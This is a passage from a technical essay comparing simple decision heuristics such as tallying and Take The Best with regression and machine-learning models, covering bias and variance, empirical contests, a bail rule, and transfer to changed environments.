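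Correlation between cues helps equal weighting because it makes errors in the weights matter less. If two cues usually rise and fall together, giving one too much weight and the other too little hardly changes the total. Suppose every pair of cues in the example had a correlation of 0.5. Regression's expected excess error would stay the same, because its weights would be less accurate but their errors would partly cancel. The squared bias of equal weights would fall by half to 0.05, and the crossover would move from 46 to 86 cases.

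### How few cases a simple rule needs

In the worked example, the analyst knew the direction of every cue. When the directions are unknown, equal weights also require some learning, and Şimşek and Buckmann calculated how much in *Learning From Small Samples*. They considered comparisons between two cases, such as which of two payments is more likely to be fraudulent. Let p be the probability that a cue gives the right answer when the analyst reads it in the right direction. The analyst looks at some training pairs that differ in both the cue and the outcome, and chooses the direction that is right more often.

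After one pair, the analyst has the right direction with probability p. The next decision is then correct with probability p² + (1 − p)², because a wrong direction still gives the right answer when the new pair is an exception to the true direction. For a cue with p = 0.75, this is 0.625. A second pair does not improve accuracy, because it either confirms the first or produces a tie that the analyst has to break by guessing. Accuracy rises to 0.672 after three pairs and 0.698 after five, against a maximum of 0.75.

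Şimşek and Buckmann point out that a single pair already gives at least 83% of the accuracy the cue can achieve. This figure makes learning look faster than it is, because guessing is right half the time. One pair gives a share of 2p − 1 of the possible improvement over guessing, which is 80% for a strong cue with p = 0.9 but only 20% for a weak one with p = 0.6. Strong cues need few cases, as Şimşek and Buckmann stress, and mistakes about weak cues reduce accuracy less.

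Take The Best also has to learn the order of the cues. For two cues with known directions, Şimşek and Buckmann found that three training pairs are enough to reach about 91% of the better cue's accuracy, even in the least favourable combination. This is again because an analyst is most likely to put two cues in the wrong order when they are almost equally good, and the mistake then loses little accuracy.

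They then tested this on 63 real data sets of 13 to 601 objects each, on subjects from biology to sport. They added training pairs one at a time and never used an object twice, so the pairs were independent. They compared tallying, Take The Best, a rule with a single cue, a variant of Take The Best with a more elaborate ordering of the cues, logistic regression, and CART, a program that learns decision trees. Tallying was generally the most accurate early in the learning curve. The later part of the average curve is harder to interpret because small data sets ran out of objects. All 63 data sets contributed at the first pair, 34 at 20 pairs and only 11 at 100.

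In a separate test, each method learned from all pairs within half of the objects in each data set and made predictions for pairs in the other half. The order was now different:

| Method | Mean accuracy on 63 data sets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART | 74.6% |
| Take The Best | 74.3% |
| Single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Tallying went from first to last as the training data grew, which is expected given its low variance and fixed bias. But the whole range is only 2.2 percentage points, so the bias can't have hurt performance much in most of these data sets.

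### When the bias is small too

A restriction does no harm if it doesn't change the decision, and dominance is one case where it doesn't. Suppose the bank compares two payments, and one looks at least as suspicious as the other on every cue and more suspicious on at least one. With any positive weights, that payment gets the higher score, so there is no reason to estimate them.

Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition. Rank the cues by importance, and score each as +1 if it points to the first payment, −1 if it points to the second and 0 if it doesn't discriminate. If the running total never falls below zero and is positive at some point, the first payment cumulatively dominates the second. To see why this is enough, write d₁, d₂, …, dₘ for the scores and D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ for the running totals. The weighted sum of the scores can be rearranged as

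(w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + … + wₘDₘ.

If the weights are positive and never increase down the ranking, no term is negative. Any set of weights in the right order therefore favours the same payment, apart from possible ties. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* (Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth, 2006) used this idea to analyse a rule that, like Take The Best, goes through yes/no cues one by one. Tallying also benefits, though it can tie where Take The Best chooses correctly. For example, scores of +1, −1 and 0 add up to zero, but the most important cue favours the first payment.

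Neither the bank's ninth payment nor payment 3 cumulatively dominates the other. Compared with payment 3, the ninth payment scores +1 for distance, −1 for the amount and −1 for the hour, so the running totals are 1, 0 and −1. With three yes/no cues, this pattern and its mirror image are the only ones in which neither payment cumulatively dominates, unless the two payments are identical on every cue. These two patterns are also the only ones in which Take The Best and tallying pick opposite payments.

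A third possibility is that the weights are non-compensatory, in which case Take The Best always agrees with the weighted sum. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a related result, which Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006) proved for cues that are independent of each other once the outcome is known. A cue's odds are its validity divided by one minus its validity, and Take The Best is the best possible rule if each cue's odds are greater than the product of the odds of all the cues ranked below it. Validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 meet this condition, because their odds are 9, 2.33 and 1.5, 9 is greater than 2.33 × 1.5, or 3.5, and 2.33 is greater than 1.5. Validities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 don't meet it, because the first cue's odds are 4, which is less than 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.4.

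In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek examined 51 natural environments and found that dominance, cumulative dominance and non-compensatory cues were all prevalent. Simple rules could therefore match the accuracy of a linear rule and occasionally exceed it.

Yes/no cues produce many such pairs even when the set of cues is arbitrary. Suppose there are five independent cues, each present in half of all cases. Two randomly chosen cases will be identical in 3% of pairs. One will dominate the other in 41%, and one will cumulatively dominate the other in 84%, which includes the 41%. If the analyst has ranked the cues correctly, the exact weights could change the decision in only the remaining 13% or so. This makes the good results of simple rules less surprising. It also means that rules with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy on the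 few pairs where they disagree.

Low bias doesn't guarantee success, because a competitor may be unbiased too. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared Take The Best with a "greedy" variant. Both start with the cue of highest validity, but after each cue the greedy variant recalculates the validity of the remaining cues on the pairs still undecided. This accounts for dependence between cues, which Take The Best ignores. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated, non-compensatory cues, Take The Best was unbiased but still predicted worse than the greedy variant. It predicted better in another environment, where every cue was as closely related to the outcome as possible but some cues discriminated more often than others. Bias played almost no part in either result, and Take The Best had lower variance only in the second environment. The usual summary, that simple rules accept bias in return for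 lower variance, therefore doesn't describe this comparison well.

The bank's payments show why recalculating validities can increase variance. Distance decides 10 of the 15 pairs that match a fraud with a legitimate payment. The other five all involve the same fraud, payment 3. On those five pairs, the amount and the hour both have a validity of 1.00, but the amount differs in only four of them and the hour in only three. Their original validities, 0.89 for the amount and 0.75 for the hour, were based on nine and eight pairs and included all three frauds.

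The simpler ordering mostly does better on real data. In 35 of Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 data sets, Take The Best was more accurate than the greedy variant at some training sizes and never less accurate. The reverse was true in four data sets. In two, Take The Best was more accurate with smaller training sets and less accurate with larger ones. There was no difference in the other 22.

### Equal shares in a portfolio

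The best-known application of equal weights outside psychology is in investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to divide money between assets to get the best balance of expected return and risk. His method requires estimates of the expected return and variance of every asset and the covariance of every pair, which makes 350 estimates for 25 funds. The alternative, known as 1/N, is to put an equal share into each of the N funds, which requires no estimates. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz himself used 1/N for his retirement savings.

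DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested the equal-shares rule on seven investment problems. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that it competed with 14 optimising models (Keller and Katsikopoulos put the number at 13). Each model estimated its parameters from ten years of data and chose a portfolio for the following month. The ten-year window then moved forward by a month, and the process was repeated. The equal-shares rule came first of 15 on certainty-equivalent return, which is the risk-free return an investor would value as highly as the risky portfolio. It came second on turnover, the amount of trading required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. None of the optimising models was consistently better.

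Ten years of returns give only an imprecise estimate of a fund's expected return. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their ten-year average has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. Two funds whose true expected returns differ by 2 points can easily appear in the wrong order. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take roughly 400 years of returns, even if the market stayed the same throughout. An optimiser makes the problem worse because it puts the most money into the funds with the highest estimates, which are disproportionately likely to be too high.

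Each test month came after the ten years used for estimation, so changes in the market, as well as scarce data, may have hurt the optimising models' performance.

### The Bayesian objection

Nothing so far shows that ignoring information is better than using it cautiously. In the worked example, the analyst has to choose between five freely estimated weights and five identical ones. But there is a middle way, which is to estimate the five weights by regression and then move each of them part of the way towards their average. Let c be the fraction of each weight's distance from the average that the analyst keeps. The expected excess error is then

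1/(n − 6) + 4c²/(n − 6) + 0.10(1 − c)².

The first term is the variance of the average weight. The second is the variance of the differences between the weights, and the third is the squared bias from shrinking those differences. With the best choice of c, the compromise beats both extremes at every sample size in the table:

| Training cases | Regression | Equal weights | Compromise | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
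| 20 | 0.357 | 0.161 | 0.146 | 0.26 |
| 46 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.040 | 0.70 |

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love turn this into a general objection. In Bayesian inference, the analyst specifies how plausible different weights are before seeing the data (the prior), then updates this using the data. A strong prior takes a lot of data to overrule. They begin with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights and is equivalent to using a prior centred on zero. They then assume that the analyst knows each cue's direction, so no weight can have the wrong sign. As this prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach one. Only the ratios matter for deciding which of two cases scores higher, so in the limit the model becomes tallying.

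They derive Take The Best from a second model, in which the prior suppresses what the data show about how the cues vary together. With an infinitely strong prior, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. If the model then follows the single cue with the strongest signal, it makes the same choices as Take The Best. With no prior, it becomes ordinary regression. On this view, simple rules sit at one end of a scale and ordinary regression at the other, and the best model will usually lie between them.

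Parpart and colleagues tested both models on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate the strengths of simple rules. They trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits. When the models had to learn the cue directions and had only 10 or 20 training pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20, and Take The Best beat it in 18. But an intermediate prior did better than either extreme in all 20. When the models were given the directions in advance, regression did better than tallying even with 10 pairs. This suggests that ordinary regression did badly in small samples largely because it gave some cues the wrong sign.

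Two other papers reached similar conclusions about Take The Best by combining many cue orders instead of using one. *Simple Trees in Complex Forests* (Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder, 2016) took a vote among orders that had done well on parts of the training data. The vote predicted which of two German cities is larger more accurately than the classic rule. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) gave every possible order and direction of the cues a probability and averaged over them. This version did at least as well as the classic rule on four data sets. Both versions still decide each comparison by one-reason rules, so the improvement came from using more of the training data.

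The mathematical point is hard to dispute, but it depends on having a suitable prior. In the worked example, the best c depends on how much the true weights differ, which the analyst doesn't know. With 20 cases, any c between about 0.06 and 0.46 beats equal weights. An analyst who chose the midpoint, c = 0.5, would have an excess error of 0.168, slightly worse than with equal weights.

Parpart and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty in their tests. They tried 21 strengths of the first model's prior and compared their accuracy on the test pairs, so they identified the best strength only after seeing the test results. They also took the known cue directions from the full data sets. An analyst with ten training pairs would have to choose the strength from those pairs or from experience with similar problems. Experience might be enough, since the best strength in each data set was roughly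 the same for all three training sizes.

### What remains of "less is more"

"Less is more" can mean two things. The first is that a restricted rule can predict better than a flexible model with unconstrained weights. The worked example proves that this is possible, and the learning curves from the 63 data sets suggest that it is common when training pairs are few. The second is that discarding information is better than giving it a low weight. Parpart and colleagues give good reasons to reject this as a general principle. Gigerenzer and Brighton are closer to them than the slogan suggests, since they cite ridge regression as an example of how adding bias can reduce overall prediction error.

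A simple rule still has a practical advantage, because it needs no tuning. Its assumptions may also match what an analyst knows. Binz and colleagues trained a model to find good decision strategies while limiting the computation it could use. When the model was given the ranking of the cues but not their weights, it learned to decide by the most important cue. When it was given only their directions, it learned to weight them equally, and when it was given neither, it learned a separate weight for each cue. The bank therefore has a reason to use tallying if its fraud experts are sure which way each cue points but can't agree on which cue matters most.

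A model with many parameters can have low variance, as the heavily regularised neural network does. Adding parameters can even reduce the variance of a model trained without an explicit regularisation penalty.

Suppose an analyst has 20 training cases and keeps adding useless cues to the original five. Regression's expected excess error is 1.1 with 10 cues in total and 18 with 18 cues. The error becomes infinite as the number of weights approaches the number of cases, because fitting the training data, including its noise, then requires huge, erratic weights. Beyond 20 cues, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. If the analyst always chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, the variance with k cues is 20/(k − 21), which is 20 at 22 cues, 1.05 at 40 and 0.11 at 200. The model with 200 weights therefore has less variance than the original regression with five,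 which has a variance of 0.36.

Statisticians call this pattern double descent, because prediction error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again as a model gets larger. More parameters reduce the variance during the second fall because they allow more ways to fit the data with small weights. Always choosing the fit with the smallest weights implicitly restricts the model, much like a ridge penalty.

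The second descent doesn't always lead to a good model. With 200 cues, the smallest weights recover only about a tenth of the true pattern, so the squared bias is 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.50. The total excess error is 0.61, higher than the 0.55 from ignoring the cues. In a large neural network, the restriction may suit the data much better, and the second minimum can then be lower than the first. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine the outcome, which also depends on whether the fitting procedure favors solutions close to the true pattern.

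## How simple rules and fitted models compare in the same population

Since the 1990s, researchers have compared simple rules with fitted models on real data sets, training both on part of each data set and scoring them on the rest. The split is random, so both parts come from the same population. A win for the simple rule can therefore support the claim that simple rules do better when data are scarce, but not the claim that they do better when the population changes.

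Simple rules and fitted models have been tested on two tasks, comparison and classification, and simple rules have done better at comparison. In a comparison, the method only has to rank two objects by some value, such as two cities by their homelessness rate. In a classification, it assigns a single object to a category, which requires a cut-off as well as a ranking.

### Choosing between two objects

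Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran the best-known contest. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, describe its 20 data sets, which had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The outcomes included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the objects and then compared pairs from the other half, over 1,000 random splits. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, list the average scores:

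| Method | Yes/no cues | Numerical cues |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |
| Take The Best | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Linear regression | 68% | 76% |
| Minimalist | 65% | – |

Minimalist is Take The Best with the cues in random order. Naive Bayes estimates how well each cue predicts by itself and combines the estimates as if the cues were independent. For the yes/no versions, the researchers split each numerical cue at its median.

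Take The Best beat regression by three points on yes/no cues and tied with it on numerical ones. Naive Bayes did two points better than Take The Best on yes/no cues. A Bayesian network, which also estimates how the cues depend on each other, did about three points better than Take The Best but needed days of computing.

Later accounts sometimes mix results from yes/no cues with results from numerical cues. Keller and Katsikopoulos give 76% for both Take The Best and regression and 69% for tallying, which makes tallying look seven points worse, although it had only yes/no cues. In *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, a review of the book that contains the contest, Collins says Take The Best reached 76% with yes/no cues alone. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, it needed the numerical values to do that and scored five points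 lower without them. Converting a cue to yes/no with a median split leaves almost half of all pairs tied on it. But two cities rarely have the same unemployment rate, so with numerical cues Take The Best usually decides on its first cue.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues then tested the methods with far less training data, using two to ten objects from each of 19 of the 20 data sets and repeating each test 5,000 times. Tallying was slightly ahead with two objects, and Take The Best with numerical cues was the most accurate method with three to ten. With seven objects, Take The Best reached 74%, only two percentage points below its score after training on half the data. Regression on yes/no cues never beat Minimalist at these training sizes, and regression on numerical cues needed nine objects to overtake tallying.

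With five to ten objects, Take The Best led the runner-up, a version of naive Bayes, by at least five points. But Take The Best used numerical cue values, while this version of naive Bayes had only yes/no cues. When Take The Best also had only yes/no cues, it did no better, so much of its lead may come from the numerical values.

Naive Bayes also needed a correction to be competitive. Two training objects make a single pair, so every cue that differs between them gets a validity of 0 or 1. Naive Bayes multiplies validities, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. Both objects usually score zero and the method has to guess, which is why its accuracy was 50%. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replaced the validity estimate R/(R + W) with (R + 1)/(R + W + 2), which keeps every estimate away from 0 and 1, and accuracy rose to 58%.

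Take The Best did well in these tiny samples even though it usually got the cue order wrong. With two to eight objects, it was more likely to misplace all three of the best cues than to place any of them correctly. The correlation between its accuracy and the quality of its cue order never exceeded 0.2, while the correlation with the number of correct cue directions was 0.6 to 0.7 for two objects. It got a cue's direction right about 60% of the time with two objects and 80% of the time with ten.

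People can often supply cue directions without any training data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked participants to judge the directions of 51 cues in ten of the data sets. Using these answers, Take The Best in most cases did as well as would be expected if it had learned its cue order from half of the objects. The researchers left out subjects such as cloud seeding, about which most people would have no useful intuition.

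In 2013, Şimşek compared one-reason rules with a stronger competitor, linear regression with an elastic net, a penalty that shrinks the weights and can set some of them to zero. She used 51 data sets, including the original 20, and gave each method much more training data, all the objects in a data set except one. Keller and Katsikopoulos report an accuracy of 79% for regression and 78% for the best one-reason rule. The rule's accuracy on individual data sets ranged from 40%, which is worse than guessing, to 92%.

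### Classifying one object at a time

Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike (2008) compared two kinds of fast-and-frugal tree with logistic regression and CART's full decision trees. They used 30 data sets from the machine learning repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), 11 of them medical. Keller and Katsikopoulos report these scores for the smallest and largest training sets:

| Share of cases used for training | Best fitted model | Best fast-and-frugal tree |
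|---|---|---|
| 15% | 76% | 75% |
| 85% | 82% | 78% |

The fitted models gained six points from the extra data, and the trees gained three. The scarcity claim predicts this pattern, but the best fitted model was already slightly ahead with only 15% of the cases.

Phillips and colleagues compared fast-and-frugal trees with stronger alternatives, including support vector machines and random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. They trained every method on half of each of ten UCI data sets and repeated this 100 times. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negative cases classified correctly. Fast-and-frugal trees, random forests and regularised logistic regression averaged 0.83, while ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.82 and CART 0.80.

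The support vector machines' average of 0.86 overstates their lead because it leaves out two data sets on which they crashed. One of these, with 68 cases and 280 cues, was the second hardest for the fast-and-frugal tree. On the eight data sets that support vector machines completed, the tree averages 0.85, about one point less than they do, and random forests average 0.86.

The use of balanced accuracy as the measure may have favoured the tree. Its largest lead was on a data set about yeast, where it scored 0.74, against 0.71 for the next best method and 0.64 for regularised regression. Only 16% of the yeast cases were positive. A model trained for overall accuracy can achieve it on such data by rarely predicting "positive", but its recall, and hence its balanced accuracy, will then be low. Phillips and colleagues ran all the competitors at their default settings, and moving the cut-off might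 have closed some of the gap. The problem can't have affected every rare category, though, because logistic regression beat the tree by 0.93 to 0.84 on a data set about hearing disorders, where 10% of cases were positive.

The successful trees also required quite a lot of estimation. In a separate comparison of construction methods, the ifan method, which tries many cut-offs and arrangements of exits, averaged 0.81. The max method, which uses median cut-offs and searches much less, averaged 0.64. The max trees also had no size limit and used 6.5 cues per case, against fewer than two for ifan, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. But it doesn't support the idea that estimating less always helps.

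*Estimating Quantities* (Woike, Hoffrage and Hertwig, 2012) tested methods on a third kind of task, estimating a number. It used 99 data sets with an average of 292 cases and reduced all cues to yes/no. One of its two simple rules, Zig-QEst, checks the cues in order and gives an estimate at the first exit it reaches. Zig-QEst and a type of neural network tied for the best predictions when half of the cases were used for training, but linear regression predicted best when three quarters were used. The other simple rule predicted poorly at both training sizes.

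In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) built rules by selecting a few cues, fitting a regularised logistic regression to them and rounding the weights to small whole numbers, so that a person can add up the score mentally. On 21 UCI data sets, rules with at most five cues and weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUROC of 87%. Logistic regression on all the cues (20 on average) did about as well, and random forests reached 92%.

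These 21 problems are classifications, but AUROC measures how often a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, so the cut-off doesn't matter. Random forests' five-point lead must therefore come from better ranking. Random forests can learn combinations of cues that a weighted sum can't represent.

### Three applied cases

Economists at the Bank of England built a fast-and-frugal tree to identify banks at risk of failure (Aikman and colleagues, 2014). According to Keller and Katsikopoulos, none of 20 logistic regressions that used the same economic indicators did better than the tree. The result is useful to a regulator who has to explain a decision to a bank. However, 20 variants of one method are a weaker test than 20 different methods would be. The economists also built the tree from indicators they had already selected.

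The second case comes from marketing, where managers of a clothing company wanted to know which customers were still worth sending advertisements to. Some of them looked only at the time since a customer's last purchase and ruled out anyone who had bought nothing for nine months. Keller and Katsikopoulos report, from work by Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008), that this rule led to more accurate decisions than a standard forecasting model. The rule needs no estimates from a new sample, but the nine months came from the managers' experience of past customers. A manager without that experience would have to estimate the cut-off from data.

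Jung and colleagues studied the third case in most detail. When someone in the United States is charged with a crime, a judge may release them until trial or set bail, which often means jail for those who can't pay. The main legal question in the jurisdiction they studied is whether the defendant will miss a court date. Jung and colleagues had records of 165,000 cases of non-violent offences and built a rule from two cues:

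| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

With a cut-off of 3.5, the rule releases a 40-year-old who has missed one court date and scores 3, but requires bail from a 25-year-old with the same record, who scores 4. Across all possible cut-offs, the rule performed almost identically to a random forest with 64 cues, and about as well as a regularised regression with the same 64. At 3.5, it would release 79% of defendants, compared with the 69% that judges released, and the estimated share who miss a court date would fall from 13.3% to 13.0%.

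Part of that estimate relies on predicted outcomes, because if the rule would release someone for whom the judge set bail, nobody knows whether that person would have come back to court. Jung and colleagues predicted these outcomes with another regularised regression, which should favour the regression rule if it favours any rule. They also checked how much the estimates would change if the judges had relied on a factor missing from the records. If this factor doubled a defendant's odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of missing a court date, the estimates typically moved by only half a percentage point.

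The other 62 of the model's 64 cues must have added little to the prediction, since scarce data can't explain this tie. Jung and colleagues fitted the rules to the released defendants in a third of the sample, roughly 38,000 people, which is enough to estimate most of the weights well, even in a model with 64 cues.

### Why near-ties are so common

Keller and Katsikopoulos attribute the small differences to the flat maximum effect, in which a weighted sum loses little accuracy as its weights move away from the best ones. Unlike the variance explanation, this one applies even when data are unlimited.

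The earlier example with five uncorrelated cues, whose true weights run from 0.5 down to 0.1, shows how little accuracy can depend on the exact weights. An analyst who knows the true weights and uses them to predict which of two cases has the higher outcome will be right in 70.3% of pairs. With equal weights, the analyst will be right in 68.1%. The two sets of weights rank the cases in the same order in 86% of pairs. Where they disagree, the cases tend to have similar scores, so even the true weights are not much better than guessing.

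If all the cues correlate with each other at 0.5, accuracy depends even less on the weights. The true weights are then right in 77.7% of pairs and equal weights in 77.0%.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that a decision based only on the best cue can be as accurate as one based on a weighted sum of all the cues. In four of the original 20 data sets, the linear model's weights were non-compensatory, so Take The Best necessarily made the same choices as that model.

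Jung and colleagues derive a formula for the loss. They treat the simple rule's score as the full model's score plus random noise, and assume that scores within each category follow normal distributions with equal variance. Let γ be the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within a category. If A is the full model's AUROC, the simple rule's AUROC is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √(1 + γ)),

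where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a full model with an AUROC of 0.90, a γ of 0.5 reduces it to 0.85. The average γ for their five-cue rules was 0.22, which would reduce it only to 0.88.

Because the full model in this calculation is a regularised regression, the formula explains why simple rules nearly match regression, but not why random forests beat both. All the linear models did badly on one of the 21 data sets, where the task was to tell whether White can win a chess endgame with king and rook against king. The answer depends on where the pieces stand in relation to each other, which no set of weights on their separate positions can capture.

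Statisticians also use a broader idea, the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the lowest achievable. The type can be as broad as "all decision trees", so models in the set can use different cues and have different structures. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model that is nearly as accurate as the best one.

Two equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same case. The bank's tree and tally were equally accurate on the known payments but disagreed about the ninth, so the bank's choice between them determines whether it blocks that customer's payment. Two models that are each 85% accurate can disagree on as many as 30% of cases, if they are never wrong about the same one.

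### Weak opponents, small data sets and selected cues

One objection to the early contests is that the fitted models were bound to fail. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, looks at the data set on school drop-out rates, where Take The Best beat regression. Regression had to estimate weights for 18 cues from about 28 of the 57 schools, and Collins is not surprised that such a model predicts badly.

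The earlier formula for regression's excess error supports him. With 18 normally distributed cues and 28 cases, the expected excess error is 18/(28 − 19) = 2 times the noise variance. Predicting the average every time would be more accurate unless the cues explain more than two thirds of the variation. No competent statistician would use unrestricted regression here, so a simple rule that beats it shows only that some restriction is necessary.

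Simple rules rarely did better than suitably restricted fitted models. Naive Bayes beat Take The Best on yes/no cues in 1999, regularised regression was a point ahead in 2013, and random forests were five points ahead of the rounded rules in 2020. Some of the later fitted models could have been stronger. Phillips and colleagues didn't tune theirs, and Woike and colleagues fixed the one adjustable setting of their neural network at 1.0 for all 99 data sets. The best evidence for simple rules against a variety of fitted models comes from Katsikopoulos and colleagues, but it applies only to ten objects or fewer, and the difference in cue format complicates even that result.

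The small data sets in the early contests also favoured simple rules. According to Collins, only two of the 20 data sets had more than 100 objects, and many had between 10 and 30. Later researchers often reused data sets, so the contests are only partly independent. Katsikopoulos and colleagues used 19 of the 20, and Şimşek used all of them. Six of the ten data sets in Phillips and colleagues' test also appear, in some version, among the 21 in Jung and colleagues'. Woike and colleagues chose all their data sets before running the first simulation, so they couldn't drop the ones that gave unwelcome results.

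A less obvious problem is that people had already selected the cues for relevance. Whoever compiled the homelessness data recorded rent control and unemployment because they seemed relevant, and left out thousands of other facts about each city. A rule that uses two or three of these cues benefits from that selection without needing training data to make it. Jung and colleagues explicitly required such cues, accepting only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the cues given and excluding images described by their pixels.

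For Jung and colleagues' bail rule, a computer first selected five cues, including unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer, which might disadvantage poor defendants. After discussions with the prosecutor's office, they kept only age and missed court dates. Those two cues were enough to match the random forest's performance, but an analyst without the office's advice or a large sample might not have found them.

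The data set with 68 cases and 280 cues gives some idea of how the methods compare when nobody has narrowed down the cues. The cases are patients who may have an irregular heartbeat, and each method learned from only 34 of them. Ordinary logistic regression did hardly better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52. The fast-and-frugal tree did far better, at 0.66. Regularised regression and naive Bayes, which unlike ordinary regression restrict what the sample can determine, did somewhat better still, at 0.70 and 0.71.

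### Pretrained models for small tables

A newer kind of model could change the comparison for small samples. TabPFN, the best-known example, is a neural network pretrained on many artificial data sets. Given a small table of cases with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new cases without fitting its weights to the table. Because the weights are fixed beforehand, their number is a poor guide to the model's variance on a user's data.

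In the Bayesian objection's terms, a pretrained model's prior comes from its artificial data sets. Parpart and colleagues identified the best strength for their prior only after seeing the test results. A pretrained model learns from the artificial data how much weight to give a small sample, so it could in principle get the benefit of a good prior without using the test results.

None of the comparisons described here included a model of this kind, so they don't show whether simple rules would keep their small-sample advantage against one. Ordinary regression's poor results with ten objects don't indicate how such a model would perform. Tallying would still have one advantage over any model given only the numbers in a table, because an expert can specify whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction.

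## Why a simpler model can transfer better to a changed environment

A simple model may predict better in a new environment because it leaves out patterns that don't last. Comparing models within a single population can't test this claim. Hand gives a medical example. Social and economic factors affect who seeks treatment at a hospital and whom the hospital accepts, so a diagnostic rule built from one hospital's patients partly reflects that hospital's intake. He expects the rule's broad features to hold elsewhere, but not its finer details.

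Lin and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem about numerical predictions. It relies on four premises:

1. The relation between cues and outcome is the sum of a simple part, which both environments share, and a remainder.
2. The remainder from the training environment carries over only weakly to the target environment.
3. The simple model leaves out the remainder.
4. The flexible model includes it.

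If all four are true, the simple model predicts better in the target environment, even if the analyst has unlimited training data. The theorem also gives "weakly" an exact meaning.

### Deriving the threshold

In the training environment s, cases with cue values X have an average outcome of ℓ(X) + gₛ(X). In the target environment t, their average outcome is ℓ(X) + gₜ(X). The function ℓ is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of the cues plus a constant. The remainders gₛ and gₜ contain whatever a linear function can't represent, such as curves, thresholds and interactions between cues. The theorem assumes that the cues have the same distribution in both environments.

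The notation ‖g‖² means the average of g(X)² over all cases, which measures the size of a remainder g. The notation ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ means the average of gₛ(X) × gₜ(X), which is positive if the two remainders tend to move the prediction in the same direction.

The linear model predicts ℓ, so in the target environment it misses the true average by gₜ. The flexible model predicts ℓ + gₛ and misses by gₜ − gₛ. Noise adds the same amount to both squared errors, which leaves

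linear model: ‖gₜ‖²

flexible model: ‖gₜ − gₛ‖² = ‖gₜ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ + ‖gₛ‖².

The flexible model's extra error is therefore ‖gₛ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩. With the transfer ratio A = ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ / ‖gₛ‖², this equals (1 − 2A)‖gₛ‖², so the linear model predicts better whenever A is below 1/2.

The simplest case is a remainder that keeps its shape and changes only in strength, so that gₜ = a·gₛ and A = a. With ‖gₛ‖² = 0.2, the errors (without the noise) are:

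| a | Linear model | Flexible model | Flexible minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.000 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.008 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.113 | +0.10 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.200 | +0.20 |
| −1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | +0.60 |

The threshold is 1/2 because, if the true correction is less than half as large as the model's, making no correction is closer to the truth than applying the model's in full.

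Splitting the training data at random gives the result in the first row, where the flexible model is ahead by ‖gₛ‖². Unless the remainder reverses direction, the linear model's advantage in the target environment can't exceed this lead, so a near-tie under a random split suggests that the linear model won't gain much of an advantage from a change.

A falling ratio might also explain Hand's results on bank loans, where the tree's lead over the linear rule faded, though he did not claim that it reversed. If A fell from 1 to about 1/2, it would produce this pattern, but Hand measured the cost of misclassification, not squared error.

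### Adding estimation error

Real training data are limited, so both models also have errors from estimation. Let V_F be the average squared estimation error of the flexible model and V_L that of the linear model. Lin and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the flexible model's expected extra error becomes

(1 − 2A)‖gₛ‖² + (V_F − V_L),

so the linear model predicts better if

A < 1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2‖gₛ‖²).

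If ‖gₛ‖² = 0.2 and the two estimation errors differ by 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.5 + 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. If 70% of the remainder carries over, the flexible model is better by 0.08 with unlimited data but worse by 0.02 with this difference in estimation error.

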